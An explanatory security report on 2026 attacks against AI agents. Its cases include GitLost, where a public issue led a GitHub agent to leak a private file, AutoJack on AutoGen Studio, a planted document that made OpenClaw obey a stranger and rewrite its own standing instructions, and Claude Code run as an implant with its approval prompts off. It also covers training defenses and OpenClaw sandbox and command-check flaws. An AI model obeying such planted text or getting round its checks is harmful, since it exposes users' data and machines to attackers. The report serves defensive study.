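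Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends that companies install packages from an internal collection of approved versions, delete build environments after each job, and block connections to unapproved addresses. Blocking these connections would also hinder many malicious skills, including those that download their program only after installation. Waiting a day before approving new releases would have kept out both Microsoft versions but not omnicogg, which was still on ClawHub two months after JFrog exposed it.

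## GitLost and AutoJack: takeover through what the agent reads

A malicious skill does nothing until someone installs it, but a hidden command can reach an agent in any text it reads during its normal work, such as a bug report, a shared document or a web page. In 2026, researchers used such text to make one agent publish a private file and to take over the computer another agent was running on.

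Reports often group these cases with attacks in which the model only has to open a web page, and a script on the page then attacks other software on the machine. Developers can patch that software, but they can't patch a model to ignore every planted instruction. They have to train the model to resist such instructions, and they also have to limit what it can do when it follows one.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

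He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents against hidden commands, describe what the model works from at each step roughly as follows:

```
Context at step t = operator's instructions + user's task
                    + earlier actions + earlier tool results

Action at step t  = text + tool calls, chosen from the whole context
```

The operator and the user write the first line of the context. Tool results contain web pages, emails and documents, which strangers can write. If an attacker changes one tool result, the changed result stays in the context and can affect every later step.

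The context contains markers that separate the user's words from a tool result, and AI companies train their models to give the user priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, and no part of the software enforces it, so a well-written text can override it. Examples from He and colleagues include texts that claim the user's task is already finished, or that present the attacker's task as routine information about the workflow. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer, an automated attacker that learns by trial and error, got hidden commands past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, even though both models rank instructions by source.

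Security researchers often compare hidden commands with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the website pastes them into its own query. Developers solved this by sending the query and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as commands. This does not work for an agent, because outside text is supposed to influence what it does. For example, a bug report may ask the reader to check a certain line in a certain file. An agent that fixes bugs should do that, even though the request comes from a stranger and has the same form as an attacker's.

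A successful attack usually goes like this:

1. The attacker puts text where the agent will read it.
2. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, or a schedule starts one, and the agent fetches the text.
3. The model takes the text as part of its task and replies with a tool call.
4. The platform checks that the agent may use this tool. It may, because the user's own tasks require the tool.
5. The tool runs with the access that the user or the organization gave the agent.

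The platform cannot catch the attack at the fourth step because the tool call does not record which sentence prompted it. A request to read a file looks the same whether the user or a stranger wanted it.

### GitLost: a public issue that exposed a private file

GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team automate chores, such as sorting bug reports, by describing them in plain language. An agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot then does the work. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow tested by Noma Security, which also found the flaw in Ruflo. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, a ticket for reporting a bug or asking a question. It read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

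Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a vice president of sales. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, in one item they asked what was in a private repository's README file, a project's introductory page. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment.

GitHub had safeguards against this, but Noma got past them by adding one linking word to the request. A commenter quoted by InfoQ thinks the word made the request look like part of the current task instead of a new instruction. That is a guess, but it fits how hidden commands generally work.

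GitLost worked only if the model obeyed the planted text. The model never ran a command for the attacker, who obtained data but not control of an account or the host. A README file is rarely very sensitive, but an agent that can read one file in a private repository can probably read the others, including any that contain passwords or keys.

Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, said that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. The attacker did not have to do anything else, but the workflow started only when someone assigned the issue, which outsiders normally cannot do on GitHub. A staff member or an automatic rule had to assign it. This is a small obstacle, because teams assign issues all day, but a team that reads issues before assigning them may notice a strange one.

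The organization also had to give the workflow access to the private repository. According to GitHub's documentation, a workflow can read other repositories only if the operator has set up an access token for them. An organization that never added such a token was not exposed to this leak. GitHub's other default protections would have helped less. The project's page describes agent jobs as read-only and sandboxed by default, with separate, checked jobs for anything the agent writes. But the agent only had to read the private repository and post a comment, and the team had set up the workflow to post comments.

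Whatever GitHub changes, the model will sometimes follow a planted request. But GitHub could stop workflows started by public issues from using tokens for private repositories, and that rule would hold however an issue was worded. The Next Web reports Noma's view that nobody can fix GitLost in code, which is too pessimistic about the platform. The rule would also break workflows that look things up in private code to answer the public, which may be why a team added the token.

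Noma itself proposed only a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. By early July 2026, GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from the news site The Register.

Other agents in software projects have broader permissions. *GitInject* (2026) describes agents in build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish code. These agents can run shell commands on the build machine and start further workflows, and they also read comments and code changes from strangers. The same kind of planted request could therefore do more than expose a file.

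### AutoJack: an agent that only had to open a page

AutoGen Studio is an open-source interface for building and testing agents with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research. Developers run it on their own computers, where it listens on loopback. On June 18, 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on it called AutoJack, which combined three weaknesses in the part of the program that connects to MCP tools:

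- The program accepted connections only from pages on the same machine. Its developers had people's browsers in mind and did not consider that an agent on the machine might open pages from the internet.
- The login check skipped the addresses used for MCP, because the developers expected the code behind those addresses to do its own check. It never did, so connections needed no login even if the operator had turned logins on.
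- The connection request could name a program, and AutoGen Studio started it. This feature was for launching MCP tools, but it worked for any program.

Microsoft's researchers built a simple agent that summarizes web pages, ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio, and gave it the address of a page they had prepared. When the agent's browser opened the page, a script on it connected to AutoGen Studio, which started the Windows calculator under the developer's account. Researchers use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. Because it ran under the developer's account, this was a full takeover.

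In this test the model did what the user asked. The page didn't need to contain instructions for the model, because the script carried out the attack once the page loaded. Microsoft also describes a version in which a comment on a legitimate news site sends the agent to the attacker's page. In that version the model does follow planted text, but only to open a link, which browsing agents do constantly.

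Even a model that ignored every hidden command would still be open to AutoJack whenever a user asked it to summarize a page containing the attack script. Microsoft acknowledges that Prompt Shields, the filter it sells to detect hidden commands, can catch a command that lures an agent to the page but not the script that runs afterwards.

The attack closely resembles Levin's attack on OpenClaw, but it goes through the agent's browser instead of the user's. This makes it harder to avoid, because an agent whose job is to read the web opens pages that nobody has vetted, while a careful person may not click on a strange link.

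Microsoft says the script passed the check on where connections came from because the agent's browser runs on the local machine, but this part of its explanation is doubtful. A browser puts the page's own site in the origin header wherever the browser runs, so a page from the internet should have failed the check. Microsoft describes its demonstration as a controlled local one, so the test page may have come from the same machine, or the program may not have applied the check properly. The doubt matters for other frameworks because a strict origin check may stop a page's script after all. It would not stop code that the agent runs itself, which can put anything in the header, but a login requirement stops both.

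The developers have since made two changes to AutoGen Studio's source code. The server now stores the name of the program to start and accepts a connection only with a matching one-time identifier. MCP connections also go through the normal login check. Neither change limits which programs AutoGen Studio can start, though Microsoft advises other developers to add such a limit.

Microsoft wrote that the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI. The Hacker News (2026) downloaded the packages and found the code in two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so ordinary installations did not include the vulnerable code. But Microsoft's statement could have misled developers who had chosen a pre-release into thinking they had nothing to fix. When The Hacker News published its article, PyPI still offered both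 versions and had no fixed package, so users had to get the fixed code from GitHub.

Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News reports any real attacks. Both advise keeping a browsing agent and AutoGen Studio in separate containers or virtual machines. The agent and AutoGen Studio then each have their own loopback address, so a page the agent opens can no longer reach AutoGen Studio.

### A document that gave a stranger control of OpenClaw

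Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a hidden command that led to a full takeover without any flaw in the code. Zenity, a security company, imagined an employee who runs OpenClaw on a work computer with GPT-5.2 as the model, gives it orders through the employer's Slack workspace, and has connected it to the employer's Google documents, email and calendar.

The attacker prepares a document that begins with ordinary business text and contains a hidden command further down. When the agent processes the document for the employee, the command leads it to add a new chat channel, a Telegram bot the attacker has already created. The command also has the agent add the attacker's Telegram account to the list of people who may give it orders. From then on, OpenClaw's sender check accepts the attacker's messages.

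Zenity's researchers then used the new channel to instruct the agent, as an owner would. They had it find files on the computer, send them to an outside server and delete the originals. They also had it download and start a remote-control program, which gave them access to the machine without going through the agent.

In Zenity's account, the document only added the chat channel, and the researchers later used that channel to change OpenClaw's standing instructions. Some summaries of the research claim instead that the document itself rewrote them. OpenClaw keeps these instructions in a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and limits, and adds them to the model's context for every conversation. The researchers had the agent create a scheduled task in Windows that rewrote the file every two minutes to keep in it an instruction to fetch new orders from their server. The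 agent would therefore still follow the attacker if the employee removed the Telegram channel, and a manual correction to SOUL.md would last at most two minutes.

A demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer comes closer to the claim about standing instructions. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw (2026) describes how the attack began with a single web page, where a hidden command imitated the special markers that OpenClaw uses to structure a conversation. The model then called a tool that runs commands without restrictions, and the resulting script planted lasting instructions in later prompts.

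The developers can block part of HiddenLayer's attack, because the platform can remove its own markers from outside text before the model sees it. The same is true of the weakness in Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, in which data attached to a chat message could end up in the user's own message without the victim seeing it. Zenity's document instead relied on the model following a request and on the agent having permission to change its own settings.

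Zenity's demonstration proves that the attack is possible with a strong model of early 2026. Zenity did not publish the hidden command or report how often it worked, so the attack might succeed one time in two or one in fifty. It also claims that changing the model would make little difference, but gives no results for other models.

### Claude Code as a remote-controlled implant

In November 2026, the security company Darktrace showed that an attacker could control Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through text files that the agent reads. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) explains that the attacker must already have broken into a developer's machine and found the user's Claude credentials there. The attack does not involve tricking the agent with a hidden command.

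Darktrace's researchers set up the machine to keep starting new Claude Code processes with the approval prompts turned off. Each process read a job from a file in a memory store, a feature of Anthropic's platform that lets agents keep notes between sessions. It carried out the job and wrote the result to another file. With nine jobs, the researchers mapped a simulated company network, found a password in a shared folder, worked out which employee's account it belonged to, and copied out a 1 GB file.

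Every job and result passed through Anthropic's servers, which Claude Code contacts regularly, so monitoring software that looks for connections to suspicious addresses would have found none. Darktrace has not seen the technique in real attacks and tested it only on Claude.

Here the attacker started the agent and gave it orders as its owner would, so better protection for the keys would help, but training a model to ignore planted text would not. Tim Bazalgette of Darktrace told Help Net Security that a standard API key gives access to memory stores, while a login through OAuth, which issues limited credentials, does not.

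### Whether better training can solve the problem

In experiments, training models reduces the success of hidden commands, often by a lot, but how much protection remains depends mainly on how hard the attacker tries.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training with a cheaper alternative, a warning in the prompt. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The warning told it to restate the user's goal, look for planted instructions and then choose an action. They measured how often hidden commands succeeded in four simulated settings, first without the warning, then with it, and finally with both the warning and special training:

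| Version of the model | All settings | Slack | Travel | Banking | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.97% | 58.10% | 32.14% | 31.25% | 1.79% |
| With warning | 14.75% | 54.29% | 9.29% | 36.81% | 3.04% |
| With warning and training | 1.05% | 1.90% | 0.00% | 4.86% | 0.17% |

The warning alone barely helped overall, and attacks in banking and the office workspace succeeded more often with it. Training made a much larger difference. Adding a line such as "ignore instructions in documents" to the prompt therefore probably won't help an operator much.

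A success rate of about 1% is still a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If 100 attempts each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because when one text fails against a model, similar ones often fail too. But an attacker can also learn from each failure and change the text. An attack that does this is called adaptive, and it tests a defense better than a fixed list of texts does.

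*SecPO* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, a model trained earlier to resist hidden commands, and found that the best of three adaptive attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time. For a model trained with SecPO's own method, the highest rate was 13.3%. The researchers trained this model on strong attacks that another program had generated and changed how the training rewards good answers, and both steps helped. The improvement is large, and the strongest attack made 800 attempts at each task, more than most attackers could make unnoticed. But a company that receives thousands of documents and tickets from outsiders would still have reason to worry about a 13.3% success rate.

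Agents that browse the web did worse in *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trained them in a simulated web. Without an attacker, the untrained agent completed 74.89% of its tasks. When Kimi K3, a large model that had played no part in the training, was allowed to write one hidden command per task, the untrained agent completed 23.00% and the best trained version 30.72%. Nearly all of the gain came from the first of three rounds of training, so more rounds would probably add little. These figures are not rates of takeover, because the failures include tasks that the attack only disrupted.

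He and colleagues tested whether an agent becomes safer if its training includes more successful attacks. Two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, generated training examples by attacking the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. The researchers trained one version of the model on each attacker's examples, then tested both versions with three attacks that neither had seen. The strongest succeeded 47.5% of the time against the version trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% of the time against the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

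He and colleagues think this happened partly because PISmith had found one trick that worked and kept rewording it. A model trained on thousands of versions of the claim that the user's task is already finished can learn to ignore that claim and still be just as vulnerable to any other trick.

This result compares two trained versions, not a trained model with an untrained one, so it does not mean that training makes agents easier to hijack, as some accounts suggest. It does mean that a developer's report of training a model on a very large number of attacks is weak evidence of safety unless the attacks also differ from one another.

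PIPETTE, the method He and colleagues propose, rewards the automated attacker for finding new kinds of tricks. A model trained to avoid hidden commands may start to refuse whenever a document looks suspicious, even though the user's request is legitimate and the answer may be in that same document. PIPETTE therefore also trains the model to ignore the command and still finish the task. In tests on AgentDojo, a standard collection of simulated agent tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded against the trained models 0 to 10% of the time, depending on the model, and the models remained nearly as good at normal tasks as before.

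These results are promising, but the researchers tested their own method on simulated tasks, and later attacks may do better, as they did against Meta-SecAlign. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* gives some reason to expect this. It tests an attack in which a group of agents search together for texts that work and share what they find. After trying it on four versions of Gemini and several open models, the researchers concluded that frontier models may remain vulnerable as attacks grow more sophisticated. They tested Gemini without the protections Google adds around it, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's finished products.

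The same study points to a weakness in many tests. A model that follows hidden commands may still refuse one it recognizes as harmful, such as a request for a password, and the test then counts the model as resistant. The study therefore uses harmless requests as well. GitLost shows why this matters in practice, since a question about a README file contains nothing that a model would recognize as harmful.

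### What limits on permissions cost

Some hidden commands will succeed, but limiting an agent's permissions reduces what those commands can do. The software enforces these limits, so unlike the protection from training, they do not depend on how the attacker words the text.

*GitInject* uses a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls three abilities together the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of them cannot leak private data to a stranger in this way. The workflow in GitLost had all three, and removing each would have had a different cost:

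| Ability removed | Effect on the attack | What the team would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private repositories | The agent has no private file to publish | Answers that draw on private code |
| Reading issues from the public | The attacker cannot reach the agent | Automatic replies to outside users |
| Posting public comments | The file stays inside the organization | Replies without a staff member's involvement |

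Most teams would lose the least by choosing the first option, because few public questions require private code. A team that needs both can run one workflow that answers the public and sees only public code, and another that staff start by hand when a question needs a private file. A team that chooses the last option could have the agent draft each comment for a person to approve. The reviewer would probably notice the contents of a private file if they read every draft carefully, but a busy project may produce dozens a day.

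The trifecta covers leaks but not all takeovers. An agent with no private data can still run an attacker's program if it has a shell, and AutoJack needed neither private data nor a way to send it out. In Zenity's case, the important permission was the agent's right to add chat channels and change who may give it orders. Few users need an agent to do this, since they set up a channel once and rarely change it. Requiring the owner to confirm such changes outside the agent would have stopped the attack at its first step and taken the owner perhaps a minute. The confirmation would have to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent with unrestricted shell access could otherwise edit the settings file directly.

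Removing one of Willison's three abilities is most limiting for agents whose whole purpose is broad access. A personal assistant that reads email, searches private files and sends replies has all three by design, and removing any of them takes away a reason for having it. The owner can still require approval before it sends anything to a new recipient, and run it under an account that cannot install programs. Some risk remains after these measures, and the model's training matters most in dealing with it.

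## Claw Chain: four flaws that combine into control of the host

Limits on an agent's permissions help only if the software enforces them correctly. In April 2026 the data security company Cyera told OpenClaw's developers about flaws in three such limits: the sandbox, the command rules, and the restriction of some tools to the installation's owner. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), published on May 15, describes how an attacker could combine the flaws to steal credentials, gain the owner's rights and keep control of the machine.

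| Flaw | Cause | Score in Cyera's report |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | A race when OpenClaw writes files for the sandbox | 9.6 (Critical) |
| CVE-2026-44113 | The same kind of race when it reads files | 7.7 (High) |
| CVE-2026-44115 | A command check that missed part of the command | 8.8 (High) |
| CVE-2026-44118 | An owner flag that the caller could set | 7.8 (High) |

The flaws affect versions up to 2026.4.21, and version 2026.4.22 fixes all four. The fixes were public by April 23, eleven days before the advisories appeared in GitHub's database, so operators who upgraded promptly were protected before the flaws became widely known.

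### Files that change between the check and the use

Both races were in OpenClaw's connection to OpenShell, one of three kinds of sandbox that OpenClaw supports. The others are a Docker container on the same machine and a separate machine reached over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. With OpenShell, a program other than OpenClaw creates and manages the sandboxes. According to the setup instructions in OpenClaw's *OpenShell*, the operator must enable a plug-in and select this sandbox, so the flaw with the highest score did not affect default installations.

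OpenClaw reads and writes some files on the host for the sandbox. It should access only one folder, so it checked that each path led inside that folder and then opened the file. Between these two steps, an attacker could replace part of the path with a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. OpenClaw would then open whatever the link pointed to, even if it was outside the folder.

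Suppose a program in the sandbox asks to save a note in an ordinary folder. After the path passes the check, the attacker swaps the folder for a link to OpenClaw's settings folder, and the note overwrites a settings file on the host. The swap has to happen in the brief gap between the check and the write, but a program can keep trying until it succeeds.

According to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), when reading a file, OpenClaw now opens it first and then checks the file it has opened, so swapping the path afterwards makes no difference. A second check before opening would still have left a gap in which the path could be swapped. For writing, OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) describes a fix that rejects unsafe links and uses write functions confined to the permitted folder.

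The developers had fixed a similar race condition only weeks before. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026), dated March 13, describes how OpenClaw, during sandbox writes, checked the final destination but not the folder where it first created a temporary file. An attacker who changed that folder at the right moment could make OpenClaw create the temporary file outside the sandbox. The fix evidently did not cover every place where OpenClaw checked a path and used it later.

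### Sandbox settings that remove the protection

An attacker can escape the sandbox without a race condition if its settings already let programs out. Suwansathit and colleagues place 39 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories at the boundary between the container and the host, 2 of them rated Critical and 14 High. In their main example, OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them.

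Those settings determine which host folders a container can see, whether it shares the host's network, and which of the operating system's restrictions apply to it. One setting could also give the container access to the socket that programs use to control Docker. A program with that access can start a second container with the host's whole disk attached, so the first container no longer confines the program, even though that container is still running normally.

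To exploit this, an attacker had to influence the settings, for example through a malicious plug-in or an agent that could edit its own configuration. The developers' fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from this that the isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults.

OpenClaw now refuses to share any host folder on a list of sensitive ones, or any folder that contains one of them. The list that Suwansathit and colleagues quote covers system folders and Docker's socket but not ordinary users' home folders, where developers often keep their keys. Blocking home folders completely would be impractical because many people keep their projects there, so operators still have to choose carefully which folders to share.

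NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) compares the standard OpenShell sandbox with NemoClaw, a hardened setup. NemoClaw keeps the host's sensitive environment variables out of the sandbox, removes tools for building programs and probing networks, and makes most of the agent's files read-only. These measures reduce what an intruder finds inside the sandbox, but they probably would not have stopped the write race, because OpenClaw itself wrote the file on the host.

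### Why approving commands by their text is fragile

OpenClaw's command rules apply to commands that run on the host. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists three settings: block every command, allow only commands on an approved list, or allow everything. CVE-2026-44115 mattered for operators who used the approved list.

A shell command can include a block of text for a program to use as input. Before passing the text on, the shell may replace parts of it, for instance with the value of an environment variable or the output of another command. OpenClaw's check missed such replacements in some blocks. The approved text could therefore look safer than what the shell would evaluate, according to GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026).

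Asking the user for approval would not reliably have helped. OpenClaw can ask only when a command is not on the list, and this one appeared to be on it. If it asked every time, the user would have had to spot the hidden part in the same text that had passed the check.

Sources disagree about what an attacker could do with this flaw. Cyera describes a leak of environment variables, including API keys, while VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-44115* (2026), the official record, describes running unapproved commands. The record fits the advisory better, because the fix rejects this kind of replacement in general, not only the kind that reveals variables. If the record is right, an attacker who combines a hidden command with this one flaw could fully take over an installation that runs approved commands on the host, without needing to escape a sandbox.

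The flaw was one of many in the command rules. Suwansathit and colleagues had already counted 77 advisories about them by mid-April, 16.4% of the total. They examine three flaws that the developers patched within three days in February:

- The shell can join a command that continues on the next line. OpenClaw's check treated the line break differently and missed a second command hidden there.
- Some programs contain many tools, including a shell. If a user permanently approved such a program for one job, the agent could later use it to run any command.
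- Many programs accept shortened names for their options. OpenClaw blocked a dangerous option by its full name but let the short form through.

The developers fixed each flaw separately, but all three came from judging a command by its text without fully working out what the command would do. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the whole group of 77 to this approach. They analyze only a few of the advisories closely, so the explanation is less certain for the rest.

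However, cases outside their detailed analysis support it. GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (February 18, 2026) describes a rule that was supposed to stop a few simple programs from opening files. OpenClaw checked the command before the shell filled in file names and variables, so the programs could read files anyway. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* describes a later fix, in version 2026.2.23, meant to make the check match what was actually executed, but CVE-2026-44115 showed two months later that the two still did not match.

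Suwansathit and colleagues suggest two remedies. OpenClaw could interpret each command exactly as the shell will, which is difficult because shells have many rules and programs add their own. Alternatively, it could start approved programs directly, without a shell, so that nothing reinterprets the text. The second option is simpler and safer, but users would lose conveniences such as passing one program's output to another in a single command.

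Even without a shell, an approved program can run code from a file, and the file can change after approval. OpenClaw tries to tie an approval to one file. A copy of its *Exec approvals* documentation describes this protection as "intentionally best-effort". If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one file, it refuses to run the command under that approval.

### An owner flag that the caller could set

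OpenClaw offers some of its tools to programs on the same machine through a loopback MCP connection, and reserves some of these for the owner. Each request carried a flag marking whether the sender was the owner, and OpenClaw accepted the flag without checking it against the sender's login. A local program with any valid token could therefore claim to be the owner. According to Cyera, it could then control the gateway's configuration, scheduled tasks and the environment in which commands run.

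Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the advisory, describes the fix. OpenClaw now issues different tokens to owners and other callers. It uses only the token to decide whether a caller is an owner and ignores any claim of ownership in the request.

OpenClaw had mistaken one sender for another in a similar way before. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how one agent session could send a message to a second session, which stored it as if the user had typed it. An attacker who misled the first agent could then give orders to the second. The developers fixed this by having the platform label each message with its source.

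Version 2026.4.22, the Claw Chain update, left another flaw in the same loopback connection unfixed. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026), the flaw let callers who were not the owner skip the restrictions on owner-only tools. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-53818* lists 2026.4.24 as the first fixed version.

### From a foothold to lasting control

Cyera describes the combined attack in four steps:

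1. The attacker gets code running inside the OpenShell sandbox, for example through a malicious plug-in or a hidden command.
2. The code uses the read race to copy files from the host, and the command flaw to obtain keys and passwords from environment variables.
3. It uses the owner flag to gain the owner's rights over the agent.
4. It uses the write race to change OpenClaw's settings or plant a program that keeps the attacker's access open.

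The combination matters because one flaw can supply what another requires. To set the owner flag in the third step, the attacker needs a valid token and a program that can reach the gateway's loopback address. Code in a separate container or on another machine normally has neither the token nor that access, but the second step may yield a token, and the command flaw may let the attacker run a program on the host.

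Cyera also notes that an attacker can use three of the flaws in parallel from the same foothold. The attack is therefore less like a chain that breaks at its weakest link, because fixing one flaw often leaves another way to a similar result:

| Flaw fixed | What the fix stops | What the attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Read race | Copying host files from the sandbox | Taking secrets through the command flaw |
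| Command check | Hiding instructions in an approved command | Copying files through the read race |
| Owner flag | Claiming the owner's rights | Changing settings files through the write race |
| Write race | Changing host files from the sandbox | Using the owner's rights to add a scheduled task |

The first two fixes are therefore needed to stop the theft of secrets, and the last two to prevent lasting control. Version 2026.4.22 includes all four, so the distinction matters more to a company that maintains its own modified copy of OpenClaw and adds fixes individually. None of the fixes removes the foothold, so an attacker may still be running code inside the sandbox after the upgrade.

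### What separate ratings miss

GitHub's database rated both race conditions and the command flaw Moderate. A company that relied on those ratings, and that upgrades quickly for High and Critical flaws but waits a month for Moderate ones, might have left most of the attack open.

The write race also shows how much one flaw's rating can change. GitHub's database gives it 5.3 under CVSS 3.1. On May 6, NVD's *CVE-2026-44112 Detail* (2026) listed 6.0 under CVSS 4.0. By May 13, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) had scores of 8.4 under version 4.0 and 9.6 under version 3.1. The flaw itself had not changed. Under version 3.1, three judgments account for the whole difference between 5.3 and 9.6:

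| Attack complexity | Scope | High impact on | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unchanged | Integrity | 5.3 |
| High | Changed | Integrity | 6.3 |
| Low | Changed | Integrity | 7.7 |
| Low | Changed | Integrity and availability | 9.6 |

The second row matches the lower of the two scores in The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026), which lists the race condition as "9.6/6.3". Analysts can reasonably disagree about attack complexity, since the attacker has to win a race but can keep trying. Rating the scope as unchanged is harder to defend, because the flaw lets an attacker write outside a sandbox. With a changed scope and damage to availability, the flaw scores 8.2 even if attack complexity is high, so GitHub's 5.3 is probably too low.

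But a better score for each flaw would still leave out the others. The owner flag scores 7.8 because the attacker must already be on the machine; it would score 8.8 if the attack worked over a network. The lower score is correct for the flaw alone, but in the combined attack the other flaws may provide that local access. Similarly, the read race's score counts only the loss of confidentiality, although a stolen token can lead to control of the agent.

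On May 7, CISA rated the technical impact of the write race as partial and that of the command flaw as total, although the write race now has the higher score. An operator choosing which to fix first would do better to check whether the agent uses OpenShell or runs approved commands on the host.

### The foothold and the evidence of attacks

The combined attack starts with getting code into the sandbox rather than connecting to OpenClaw from outside, so Cyera's counts of 65,000 and 180,000 publicly reachable servers are a poor measure of how many installations were at risk. An attacker would have had few ways to get code in through an agent that handled only its owner's files and used no outside skills.

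Many other agents install skills from strangers and read text that may contain hidden commands, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker can gain a foothold in them. Needing a foothold makes the attack less likely, but a sandbox that fails once an attacker has one is still flawed.

Some attackers would not need this combination of flaws. OpenClaw runs certain plug-ins alongside the gateway, outside the sandbox, and its security model treats installed plug-ins as trusted. An attacker who persuades a user to install a malicious one can therefore already run code on the host. An attacker who controls an agent can do the same if the agent has no sandbox and may run any command. The two races therefore mattered most to operators who used OpenShell as an extra precaution.

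No source reports a real attack using these flaws. CISA's May 7 assessments of the write race and the command flaw record neither exploitation nor public attack code, which CISA had noted for Levin's flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) says the write race is not in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws and estimates the chance of exploitation at under 1%. These assessments date from May, but eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover* also notes that Cyera reported no attacks when it published the details.

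Cyera warns that each step can look like normal agent activity, which would make attacks hard to notice. That is plausible, since agents routinely read files and run commands, though Cyera also sells products for detecting such misuse. The company advises operators to upgrade within 24 hours, assume that any key the agent could reach may have leaked, and replace those keys. Replacing the keys is a sensible precaution for an older installation that ran strangers' skills or read outside text, but upgrading is probably enough for one that did neither.

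## How much whole-platform reviews of OpenClaw found

Cyera found its four flaws by looking closely at a few of OpenClaw's protections. Other researchers tried to cover the whole platform, and their totals range from 15 to 680, mainly because they counted different things. A scanner's total includes every piece of code that resembles a known mistake, while an official advisory normally exists only once the developers have accepted a report as a real flaw.

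### The 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues reviewed known flaws in OpenClaw rather than searching for new ones. They sorted the 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026, by the component that contained the flaw, as they had done in February with the first 190.

| Component | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
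| Command rules | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools for files, browsing and other tasks | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway and the message channels account for just over half of the advisories. The gateway also has the most serious ones, with 7 rated Critical and 47 High. The command rules fell from first to third, although researchers reported 31 more flaws in them. The shares depend partly on where people looked, so a component may have few advisories because people examined it less.

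The paper's detailed chapters still use the February counts of 35 advisories for the channels, 40 for the gateway and 7 for plug-ins. The final count for plug-ins is four times as high.

The paper also describes the first 73 advisories, up to February 16, as a coordinated audit. That seems to be a mistake, because the credits suggest that many researchers worked separately. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* lists who received credit for all 73. His own company, AISLE, received the most with 15, five other contributors received between 4 and 9 each, and other people received the rest.

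### One mistake in many channels

The study's clearest example of a repeated mistake is the display-name flaw, which let a stranger give the agent orders through Nextcloud Talk. The attack worked as follows:

1. The operator adds "alice" to the list of people who may give the agent orders, meaning the account whose permanent ID is alice.
2. Another user of the same Nextcloud server changes their display name to "alice", which any user can do.
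3. That user sends the agent a message. OpenClaw looks for the sender's permanent ID on the list and does not find it.
4. OpenClaw then looks for the sender's display name, finds "alice", and accepts the message.

The developers had included the second comparison on purpose, as a convenience. Their tests checked only that matching by name worked, not whether it was safe.

Telegram gives each account a permanent number and also lets users choose a username. If a user gives up a username, someone else can claim it. If an operator had listed a friend's username, the agent could end up taking orders from a stranger who had never planned an attack. The developers stopped accepting usernames and reversed the test, which now checks that the channel rejects them.

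They also added a repair tool that replaces each listed username with the matching account number, because the change would otherwise have locked out people the operator had approved. If a stranger had already claimed one of those usernames, the tool would presumably enter the stranger's number, so operators should check the list after running it.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February collection to this mistake. Every affected platform documents which identifier is permanent, but the developers of each channel's code chose which one to use, and names are easier to read and type than account numbers.

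The other 22 advisories also reflect the lack of shared code. Ten concern webhooks, the automatic messages a service sends to OpenClaw when something happens. OpenClaw should check each message's signature to make sure the message is genuine, but some channels skipped the check, for example when a request seemed to come from the machine running OpenClaw. The remaining 12 concern channels that leaked credentials or passed planted text to the agent.

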